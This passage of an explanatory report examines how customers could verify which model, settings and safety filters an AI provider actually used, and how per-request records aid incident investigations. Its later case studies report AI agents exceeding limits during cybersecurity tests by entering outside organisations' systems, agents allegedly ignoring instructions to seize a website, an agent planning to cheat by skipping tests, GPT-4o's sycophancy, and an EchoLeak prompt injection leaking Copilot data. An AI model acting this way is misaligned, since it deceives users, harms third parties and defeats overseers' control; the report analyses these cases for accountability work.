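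Besides substituting a model, a provider could misreport token counts, which would change what the customer pays. Providers bill for reasoning tokens even when they hide the text. An example call in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) had 2,624 reasoning tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider could report more than the model generated.

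Lin and colleagues compared what the ten gateways charged for GPT-4o with their published prices. Eight charged the expected amount, one charged 7.6 percent too much and one 62.8 percent too much. But they calculated the expected amounts from the gateways' own token counts, so this check would not detect a false count.

*CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted third party check hidden tokens without publishing them. The provider would supply numerical fingerprints of the tokens, joined by hashes, and the auditor would check the number of tokens and their relevance to the answer. In experiments, this caught up to 94.7 percent of inflated counts. *Token Inflation* (2026) then showed that a dishonest provider could evade CoIn while inflating counts by 1,469 percent on average, so that 1,000 real tokens would be billed as about 15,700. The provider could also evade another audit while inflating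 counts by 50.85 percent, even when the customer saw all the reasoning.

These experiments show what a provider could do without being caught, but not whether any provider has done it. They also show why publishing the reasoning text would not be enough, since the provider would still control the evidence the auditor relies on.

### What is known about the main laboratories

The evidence against some resellers is strong enough that buyers should test a reseller before relying on it. Among hosts of open models, undisclosed differences in settings and numerical precision are common, but deliberate substitution is much less well documented.

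Much less is known about whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google serve the models they name. The reseller and gateway studies use these companies' official APIs as the standard of comparison, so they could not detect a substitution by the companies. For example, Lin and colleagues trained their classifiers to recognize GPT-5 using outputs from OpenAI's own service. If that service had been running a different model throughout, the classifiers would have labeled that model's outputs as GPT-5.

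Outsiders can still compare a closed model's current API answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues suggest this as another use of their test. The bank could save answers to a fixed set of prompts and repeat the prompts each month. A sudden difference would show that something had changed behind a supposedly fixed snapshot, but not whether the cause was a different model, a new watermark or a bug fix like the one OpenAI made in September. The comparison also could not reveal a substitution made before the bank saved its first answers.

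## Can a provider prove that its record is true?

Black-box tests can't confirm the record of a single request, so the provider has to supply evidence of its own.

A provider can sign a false model name as easily as a true one, so a digital signature on the record, like the one on a content credential, does not by itself prove that the record is true.

### Signed, chained and witnessed records

The experimental protocol that Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, describes gets as much as it can out of signatures. It first separates events that ordinary logs tend to merge. Suppose the bank lets its assistant make transfers, and a separate program checks each one. The program decides to block a suspicious transfer. A typical log might contain the single entry "transfer blocked", while AIREP has four types of record:

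| Record | In the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The checking program decided to block the transfer | Whether it sent an instruction |
| Control | The program sent the instruction, or the payment system received it | Whether the payment system acted |
| Execution | The payment system reports that it carried out the instruction, failed or held back | Whether the money stayed where it was |
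| Effect | Someone looked at the account afterwards and recorded its state | Whether blocking the transfer was the right decision |

An instruction has separate Control records for sending and receipt, because the sender can't confirm what arrived. The Control record also contains a hash of the authorised action, and the Execution record contains a hash of the action taken. If the payment system cancelled the wrong transfer and recorded this accurately, the two hashes would differ.

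Each record also contains the hash of the one before it, as in the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues built. Abak defines three levels of assurance for these chains. The lowest, AIREP-Core, requires only well-formed records and matching hashes, so anyone could have made up the whole chain. AIREP-Authenticated adds a signature from a key that the checker already accepts as the producer's. AIREP-Witnessed adds a second signature from an independent party, covering the latest hash, the number of records and the time.

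The witness matters because a provider can rewrite its own records. After a complaint, it could delete the last fifty records, or it could change one, recalculate every later hash and sign everything again. The new chain would pass the first two levels, but it would not match the hash that the witness signed. The provider would therefore have to lie before the witness signed, when it would usually not know which answers anyone would investigate.

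Abak states that none of the levels establishes that a report is true. A producer can also leave out an event, so the lack of an Execution record does not show that nothing happened. A dishonest witness can sign two versions of a chain and show them to different people, who would discover this only by comparing their copies or using a public log.

Hashes can also leak information. If a text is short or predictable, someone can hash likely versions until one matches. If a bank kept only hashes of its answers to protect customers' privacy, someone could still recover an answer such as "Yes, we can reverse it."

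In September 2026 the protocol was still at an early stage. One outside developer had written software that produced records in an older version of the protocol, and another had written a checker for the current version. Nobody outside the project had shown that independently written software could both produce and check records in the same version.

### Running the request again

A more direct check is to rerun the request on the stated model and compare the answers, but they usually differ even when the provider is honest.

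One reason is that models choose words partly at random. The provider can remove this variation by disclosing the seed, the number that determines the output of its random number generator. The other reason is rounding. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if you start from the left, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time, but 101 if you add the two small numbers first. The order on a real server depends on its chips, its software and the other requests it is handling. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the model's top-ranked token, and got 80 different answers.

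Token-DiFR, the main method in that paper, tolerates small differences of this kind. Once the model has scored the candidate tokens, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can recreate the noise exactly. For each token in the answer, the verifier calculates:

gap = (score + noise of the verifier's best token) − (score + noise of the claimed token)

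The software scales the noise by the temperature setting. Suppose the provider's answer contains "three". The verifier calculates a total of 5.25 for "three" (a score of 4.60 plus noise of 0.65) and 5.30 for "two" (a score of 5.00 plus noise of 0.30). The verifier would have chosen "two", but rounding could explain a gap of only 0.05. If the answer instead contained "ten", with a total of 2.10, the gap would be 3.20, and rounding would be a poor explanation.

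The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model together, which often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer again would. When the provider is honest, more than 98 percent of tokens match and have a gap of zero. But a slightly altered model also picks the same token most of the time, so the verifier has to average the gaps over many tokens.

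The paper measures success by AUC, which is 0.5 for a test no better than chance and 1 for one that separates two groups perfectly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It can also detect 8-bit quantisation, which the black-box tests mostly miss, within a few thousand tokens. It performed worse when the honest baseline included several kinds of hardware. It could not reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 in that setting for the largest of the three models tested.

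The bank's 100-word answer has only about 130 tokens, so Token-DiFR would normally check a batch of answers rather than that one alone. A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far less text. The provider saves a compressed copy of the model's internal values as it runs, and the verifier compares that copy with its own. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with the same AUC. But this method does not check how the software chose the words, so a provider could write an answer by hand, run the real model over it and save values that match. The provider would still have to pay to run the real model, so Activation-DiFR removes most of the financial reason to substitute another model, but it does not stop a provider from editing the answer.

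For Token-DiFR, the verifier needs the weights to calculate the scores and the seed to recreate the noise. It also needs the full context, including hidden instructions and reasoning, because each token's score depends on everything before it. Without the seed, the verifier could still measure how improbable the tokens were on average, but this test is easy to fool. It did little better than chance at detecting a 4-bit model whose temperature had been adjusted until its average matched the original's.

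Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, so they can't use either method. Customers of an open model's host can start today by requesting answers at temperature zero, which need no seed. But a dishonest host could notice these requests and use the real model only for them.

Replay is still useful to providers. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a bug had stopped its software from choosing the most likely tokens, and that it had missed the problem for weeks. A replay could have revealed the bug, but a record of the model's name would not have. A provider could also invite an auditor to run replays on its premises. The auditor could confirm that the answers came from the weights it was given, but would need other evidence that the provider had advertised and tested those same weights.

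### Letting the chip sign

Hardware attestation provides evidence from the chip instead of from the company that operates it. The chip runs software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the machine's operator can't read or change. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result. The measurement is essentially a hash, and the signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer.

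Cai and colleagues explain how to build a model service this way:

1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and measures the core of its operating system and its startup files.
2. A startup program checks the rest of the disk, including the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks the hash of the model's weights.
4. It also creates a key pair inside the protected area. Customers use the public key to confirm that their connection ends there, so the provider can't alter messages on the way.

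The customer compares the signed measurement with one calculated from the published source code, so the software has to be open for inspection, but the weights can stay secret. For an open model, anyone can calculate the correct hash of the weights. For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest checking that the same model name always goes with the same hash.

That would catch a provider that switched models later, but not one that had used a cheaper model under that name from the start. The hash would be more informative if an outside evaluator had tested the model in the same kind of protected environment and published the hash with the results. A customer could then match an answer to the evaluation of the exact model version that produced it. Abraham and Bucknall found that no provider allows this today.

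The software in the protected area could also use its key to sign each per-request record. The provider could then put a false model name in a signed record only by exploiting a flaw in the chip or in software that outsiders had inspected.

The cost is fairly low. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100, with and without protection:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without protection | With protection | Overhead |
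|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.38% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.88% |
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.23% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.18% |

A commercial service handles many requests at once, so the 2.88 percent loss of throughput is probably the most relevant figure. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested a newer H200, the loss shrinks under load because protection mainly slows the movement of data in and out of the GPU, and the GPU spends more of its time computing when batches are larger and inputs are longer. Services that often load different models may lose more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study in which swapping models took longer with protection on.

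Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support attestation, and *OTRO* (2026) lists the H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 among them. The GPUs need a CPU with a matching feature, such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. *OTRO* says that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production services on this technology. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the technology does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

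Customers must now trust the chip maker instead of the provider's word. Someone who obtained the chip maker's signing keys could forge a measurement, and flaws in its firmware could expose the protected area. Customers must also trust whoever inspected the software. And because the measurement describes what the machine loaded at launch, it would not reveal an attack that took over the software later.

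### Proving the calculation itself

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip maker as well. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets a reader check that a statement is true without learning anything else. A provider could use one to prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret.

It may seem odd that anyone could check a calculation without repeating it. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how this can work. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, W and X, gives Y. If each table has 4,096 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers, r, and test whether:

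Y × r = W × (X × r)

This check takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong Y will almost certainly fail it. Language models consist largely of such table multiplications. Proofs of inference use more elaborate random checks, along with commitments, which fix the provider's secret numbers in advance without revealing them.

The provider does most of the extra computation. *DiFR* cites a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Newer systems are much faster. Song cites FlashProve, a separate project despite the similar name, which can handle a 400-billion-parameter model. Its proving time per GPU is about 72 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text.

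#### Proving a random sample

Proving takes even less computation if the provider proves only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a method called Sampled Layerwise Proofs, which divides a model's run into chunks. The provider commits to the numbers that pass between the chunks before a random draw selects which chunks it must prove. It must always prove the first and last chunks, which connect the calculation to the prompt and the answer.

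For Llama 2 70B, the largest model tested, the run had 163 chunks. Committing to the boundaries and proving five of the chunks took about 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46.3 seconds. But the model first had to be run in the special form that the proof requires, which took 13.5 hours for a sequence of at most eight tokens.

The method sets no fixed limit on undetected errors, since any chunk outside the sample could be wrong. If three of the 161 other chunks are chosen at random, a single bad chunk has a 1.9 percent chance of being included. If half of the 161 were bad, the chance of catching at least one would be about 87 percent. A complete switch to another model would affect nearly every chunk, so even a small sample should catch it. Providers can also prove every chunk. On the much smaller TinyLlama, proving all 47 chunks took 1,256 seconds, compared with 277 seconds for seven.

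The random draw has to come from outside the provider. If the provider's own commitments determine the sample, the provider can change a number, see which chunks are selected, and try again until the sample leaves out the bad ones. Each attempt took Lim and Yong about 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2.

The prototype has two further limits for a commercial service. It is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs may reveal something about the weights. The proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic. For TinyLlama, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at about 85 percent of 334,705 positions, and nobody has measured the agreement for the 70B model. Lim and Yong's employer, TrueOpen, plans to use the protocol commercially.

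#### A proof designed for closed models

Song's FlashProve-Next tries to overcome both limits. The provider publishes one commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words. The model then runs in its normal floating-point form while the server records intermediate values. Afterwards, the provider proves that a random sample of the calculations and word choices was correct, within the rounding error that the hardware could produce. Anyone with an ordinary computer can check the proof, and the weights, prompts and hidden reasoning stay secret.

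| Model | Random checks | Time to prove | Total time, including preparation | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | 450 s | 570 s | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 160 s | 273 s | 7.2 s |

The larger model was quicker only because it had far fewer checks. Two of its six checks were on word choices, so an answer with half its tokens replaced would have passed both of those checks a quarter of the time. Song also proved one component of a 30-billion-parameter model's run, but not a full answer. All of these models are small by commercial standards.

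In a separate test on the 0.6B model, the checker accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones. These included a 4-bit version of the model, skipped layers, a changed hidden prompt and an edited reply.

Song acknowledges that, at the default tolerance, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and the proof's guarantee would still hold. The reasoning is that the usual ways of saving money affect much more than half, since a cheaper model changes nearly every step. In the mode that does not rely on outside randomness, reducing the tolerance from 50 to 10 percent would increase the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

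For the bank, a proof could therefore rule out a wholesale switch of models but would not guarantee every word. If the provider changed "can" to "cannot" in the answer about the transfer, it would alter one or two of 130 tokens, far below the limit.

Proving the 0.6B model's answer took about 103 times as long as producing it. Song suggests that providers commit to every response but prove no more than 1 percent of them, chosen at random. Proving 1 percent would roughly double the total computation. This would deter routine cheating, but the customer's answer would probably not be one of those proved. An investigator could get a proof of that answer later only if the provider had kept the intermediate values, which take up far more space than an ordinary log entry.

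### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can establish | Who can check | Cost | Closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and witnessed records (AIREP) | Who made the records, and that the chain still matches what the witness signed | Anyone with the records who accepts the keys and the witness | Not measured | Yes, but the records can be false |
| Replay (Token-DiFR) | That a batch of answers fits a given model and settings | Someone with the weights, full context and seed | Nothing extra for the provider; one pass through the model for the verifier | Only by the provider or an auditor with access |
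| Hardware attestation | That a genuine chip loaded the inspected software, which checked the weights' hash | Anyone who trusts the chip maker and the inspection | 3 to 15% of throughput in one test | Yes |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | That the selected chunks are correct for a whole-number version of the model | Anyone with the model's public verification data | 21 minutes for a 70B model, after 13.5 hours of running it | Not safely, because proofs may reveal something about the weights |
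| FlashProve-Next | That more than half of the computation and of the tokens followed the committed model | Anyone | 9.5 minutes for a 0.6B model | Yes by design; tested only on open models |

Attestation currently looks like the most practical choice for closed models. It works at full scale on hardware that providers can already buy, and its overhead is a few percent rather than a hundredfold. FlashProve-Next requires less trust, but Song has not yet shown a complete proof for a model of commercial size. The methods can also be combined; AIREP, for example, leaves hardware attestation out of its core but lets a record refer to it as outside evidence.

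### Could a provider prove that a safety filter ran?

All of these methods except AIREP focus on the model that wrote the answer. It is harder to verify that a safety classifier ran, because it usually leaves no trace in the answer. If the classifier finds nothing wrong with the customer's question, the answer is the same as if it had never run.

An AIREP Decision record can state that a filter released, blocked or redacted something, and include a hash of the input. The format suits the claim well, but the provider could sign the record without running the filter.

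Replay doesn't help much either. An auditor with the classifier's weights could run it on the same question and check the result against the record. But most questions are harmless, so a provider that skipped the classifier and always recorded "no problem found" would nearly always pass this check. Saving a compressed copy of the classifier's internal values, as Activation-DiFR does for language models, would work better because the provider would have to run the classifier to produce that copy. *DiFR* does not test this use.

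The first version of FlashProve-Next does not cover outside classifiers, although Song says a provider could cover one by publishing a separate commitment to it. For now, the system accepts an empty answer with a public code indicating that a classifier blocked the request, but the proof does not show that the classifier did so.

Attestation seems the most promising here too. The provider could put the filtering classifier in the protected area with the model and write the software so that it releases an answer only after the classifier has run. Anyone who inspected the code and checked the measurement would then have good evidence that the classifier ran on every request. That evidence would not show that the classifier worked well, and it would not cover checks elsewhere, such as OpenAI's tracking of risky behaviour across an account. Cai and colleagues do not discuss filters, so this is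 an untested extension of their design.

These methods would catch only some of the ways a provider could secretly weaken an answer, as Anthropic planned to do for some requests in June 2026. FlashProve-Next checks the hidden prompt against the published commitment, so it would expose a prompt altered for one customer. It might miss a steering vector applied at a single layer, because that could affect much less than half of the computation. Neither method would expose a safeguard that the provider had built into the committed configuration or the inspected software from the start, unless someone recognised it.

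## Does a per-request record help to investigate incidents?

A trustworthy record can narrow an incident down by showing which requests went wrong together and what they had in common, such as a model version or a group of servers. To find out why they went wrong, investigators often also need the prompts, tool results and history of changes to the system, most of which a per-request record doesn't contain.

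### Three kinds of cause

For incidents that involve AI agents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method based on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which they sort into three categories:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, its system prompt (the standing instructions) and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its inputs and tools.
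- Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools available and the information the agent received.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The term does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

The bank assistant's wrong answer about the transfer could have any of these causes. The system prompt may contain an old rule (a system factor). The tool that looks up the current rules may have reached its request limit, and the assistant then gave a generic answer (a contextual factor). Or the assistant may have received the right rule and overlooked an exception (a cognitive error). A record with a failed tool call would point straight to the tool. If the lookup succeeded, someone would have to read the system prompt and the retrieved rule to choose between the other two explanations.

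Ezell and colleagues also set out which information can help to identify each kind of cause. This is a condensed version of their table:

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts and outside information, such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Logs of the scaffolding | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning traces, responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
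| Log metadata, such as times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | No | No |
| Configuration, such as version, seed and temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | No | Yes | No |

Most of a per-request record falls under log metadata and configuration. The table marks both as relevant to every kind of cause, which seems too broad, since a timestamp can't show that an assistant misread a rule. Metadata helps investigators match the text, tool results and change logs to the right request. Configuration mainly helps them reconstruct an incident by running the same version again under the same conditions. Knowing the exact version also lets them group incidents that involve the same system.

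A model's reasoning trace is often the most direct evidence of a cognitive error. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always reflect the process that produced the answer.

### A fictional diagnosis

Schmalbach illustrates the proposed route receipt with an invented company, Northstar, whose software summarises contracts for lawyers. Northstar tests the software with the alias contract-pro-latest and releases it. Two months later, a summary describes a duty to cover another party's losses as unconditional, although the contract contains an exception. The receipt for that request lets the team work through the possible causes:

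| Possible cause | Evidence in the receipt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A backup model answered | No fallback | Ruled out |
| The request lost its priority capacity | Priority requested and delivered | Ruled out |
| The software cut the input short | Input not truncated | Ruled out |
| The answer reached its length limit | Response complete | Ruled out |
| The file search missed the exception | Six passages retrieved, with their identifiers | Read the passages |
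| The model changed after testing | Version of 18 April served | Compare with the version Northstar tested |
| The prompt was badly worded, or the uploaded file was corrupt | None | Check elsewhere |

Northstar had tested the 2 March version of the model, so the team can rerun the summary on that version with the same six passages and see whether the exception returns. In Schmalbach's story, the newer model condenses exceptions more aggressively. Northstar could fix the problem by pinning a model version, adding a test for such exceptions, or extracting them in a separate step.

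The receipt only suggests that the version change was a cause. Confirming this requires the rerun, which is possible only if Northstar kept the passages and the provider still offers the March version. Schmalbach designed the incident to show what a receipt can do, so it illustrates the idea well but is not evidence that receipts work in practice.

### Comparing many requests

Some faults are hard to see in any single request but obvious in a comparison. Suppose 0.8 percent of a service's requests reach a faulty group of servers, where 20 percent of answers fail, and 1 percent of answers fail elsewhere. These failure rates are hypothetical. The overall rate would be:

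0.008 × 20% + 0.992 × 1% ≈ 1.15%

In 10,000 requests, this means about 115 failures instead of 100. The total often varies by about 10 through chance, so nobody could be confident that anything had changed. But if each record identified the group of servers that handled the request, engineers could compare the groups. Sixteen of the 80 requests on the faulty servers would have failed, compared with about one at the normal rate.

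The engineers also need to know which answers failed, and the record doesn't contain that. If customers complained about one failure in ten, those 10,000 requests would produce only one or two complaints about answers from the faulty servers and roughly ten about answers from the others, too few for a firm conclusion. A provider with a million requests would receive complaints about 2 percent of the answers from the faulty servers, or about 160 complaints, compared with 0.1 percent of the answers from the others. The field is therefore much more useful to a large provider than to one bank.

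Comparisons can also mislead. A router may send the hardest questions to one model, which then fails more often even though nothing is wrong with it. An engineer who checks twenty irrelevant fields at the usual 5 percent significance level should expect about one to look suspicious by chance.

### Anthropic's server bugs, 2025

The 0.8 percent in that example comes from a real fault, which Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes. From 5 August, the company sent about that share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which it had configured for a forthcoming feature that accepted much longer inputs. On 29 August, a change in how it distributed traffic made the problem worse, and at the peak on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. With the hypothetical failure rates above, the overall failure rate would then have been about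 4 percent.

Once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up messages would probably go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Google's cloud platform, the fault affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

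The model field probably wouldn't have helped customers, because the misrouted requests still seem to have gone to Sonnet 4. A label for the group of servers that handled each request would have been more useful. An arbitrary code such as "pool B" would have let customers compare the labels on their good and bad answers while revealing little about Anthropic's infrastructure.

Anthropic was in a better position. It evidently had some record of the routing, because it could later calculate how many requests had been misrouted. But it lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately link them to that day's traffic change.

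Anthropic also says that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. A request ID on each complaint might have helped, because engineers could have compared complaint rates between groups of servers without reading conversations. They would still have needed some of the text to reproduce the faults.

The third bug would have been difficult to diagnose even with a good record. It came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. A field for the chip type and software build could have identified the affected servers, but not the compiler error. Anthropic could not reproduce this bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

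### Claude Code, spring 2026

A similar problem arose the following spring in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered the underlying models. The last column of this table shows what a record could have contained.

| Change | Dates | Possible evidence in a record |
|---|---|---|
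| Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The effort setting |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Fewer cached tokens |
| Anthropic added an instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | A version number or hash for the system prompt |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's own use of the program nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems.

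The clue to the second change was in the token counts, which are recorded for billing. Deleting the reasoning stopped the service from reusing earlier work, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Someone who compared the counts before and after an idle hour might have noticed a difference, but the counts would not have explained it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions.

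A recorded prompt version would have shown when the new instruction was added, but not how much harm it did. Anthropic measured the harm by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. The company gives much of the credit to users who sent feedback or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

### Changes to training and prompts at OpenAI and xAI

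In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT therefore ran at least three combinations of model and prompt in less than a week. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

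If each answer had come with a snapshot name and a prompt version, users and researchers could have sorted their saved conversations by configuration. Sorting by date alone would have been less reliable, because users could have had different versions at the same time during the rollout and the rollback. A record that identified only the model would not have shown Sunday's change.

A version field could not have explained the flattery, however. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had combined to cause it. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. To test this explanation, an outside investigator would need the training records and probably the ability to run experiments. Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations and user trials had looked good, although some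 expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The cause was much simpler in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A hash of the prompt in each response would have shown outsiders that the instructions had changed, and roughly when. It would not have revealed the new wording, which would have explained the strange answers. To find out who made the change and whether anyone approved it, an investigator would need an internal record of decisions, such as the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose.

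### EchoLeak, 2025

EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Here the list of sources that Copilot consulted would probably have been the most useful part of a record. It could have shown that an email from outside the organisation was part of the request, and a safety field could have shown that no filter had acted. If Microsoft or a customer's administrators knew which email was malicious, they could have searched the records for other requests that included it. The time and system version would have shown whether each request came before or after the fix.

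Ezell and colleagues argue that to establish why the attack worked, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and output, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft's public notices did not contain enough information to tell which.

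### Agents that left test environments, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) relies mainly on full transcripts. The company reviewed 141,006 stored test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. It began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so its transcripts would have been gone if Anthropic had deleted them after 30 days.

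The written reasoning in the transcripts let investigators distinguish how three models responded to reaching real systems. One model recognised that it had reached a real system and continued. Another considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a third stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Investigators could have used times, model versions and network addresses to establish that the models had contacted outside systems, but not to distinguish these three responses.

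Anthropic ran these tests on infrastructure that had no access to customer data, so the investigators did not face the privacy limits that had slowed them in 2025. But a stored record helps only if someone reviews it, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. It was also discussing a review by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which would have access to all the transcripts and could run the relevant models.

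The affected organisations had much less information. Any response metadata would have gone to the laboratory or its partner, so the organisations had to rely on their own logs. The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity. An agent identifier of the kind researchers proposed in 2024 could help in principle, but an agent that enters a system without permission may not present one.

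Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's models entered, detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reports access to some internal datasets and credentials. At that time, the company was still assessing whether customers' data had been affected. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that reviewed logs showing no bulk copying would not prove that no data left the system.

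The European Commission's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office asked about subjects such as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. This description doesn't make clear whether it also asked for logs of individual requests to the models. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

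### Would investigators find the cause faster?

These cases suggest where a record would help, but they are a weak test, because the right field is easy to pick out once the cause is known. The main proposals don't provide a stronger test. Schmalbach leaves it to future work to check whether receipts would have made public incidents easier to detect, explain or reproduce. Ojewale and colleagues used imagined cases for their audit trail, and Ezell and colleagues had only public information about EchoLeak. None of the three compared investigations with and without the records they recommend.

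Researchers could test whether per-request records help without much difficulty. They could plant faults in a test service, such as a changed prompt, a failed lookup or a different model version. They could then give one group of engineers the records and another group only the questions and answers, and measure how often and how quickly each group found the cause. The test should include some faults that leave no trace in the record, because a detailed record might lead engineers to spend time on irrelevant differences.

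### What incident reports ask for

Public incident databases contain little of the information needed to investigate an incident. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely on news articles, and other databases depend on what people have published or submitted voluntarily. Ezell and colleagues found that these databases lacked activity logs, system details and information about tools.

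The AI Incident Database classifies incidents by features such as the sector, the type of harm and whether the system was in development or in use. These categories help people spot trends, but they can hide important differences. For example, two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle could look alike in a database even if unexpected braking caused one and a misidentified stop sign caused the other.

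The OECD monitor's entry on Anthropic's test incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that refers to "Claude AI models" without naming the versions. Anthropic had named two of the three models, so a researcher who wanted to group incidents by version would have to return to the company's own report.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about an event in May. In that event, thousands of AI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website.

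Under the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, companies would report the chain of events that led to an incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, and analyze the root cause, including the outputs that contributed and the factors behind them. Ezell and colleagues noted at the time that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on. Under the draft's wording, the report would also depend on which logs the company had kept.

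Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some facts in the report and keeping the more sensitive ones for investigators who ask:

| Subject | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version; links to public documentation; settings such as temperature and seed | Training information, change logs and secure access to the same version |
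| Tools | Name, version, permitted actions and access requirements | Attempted actions, returned information, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

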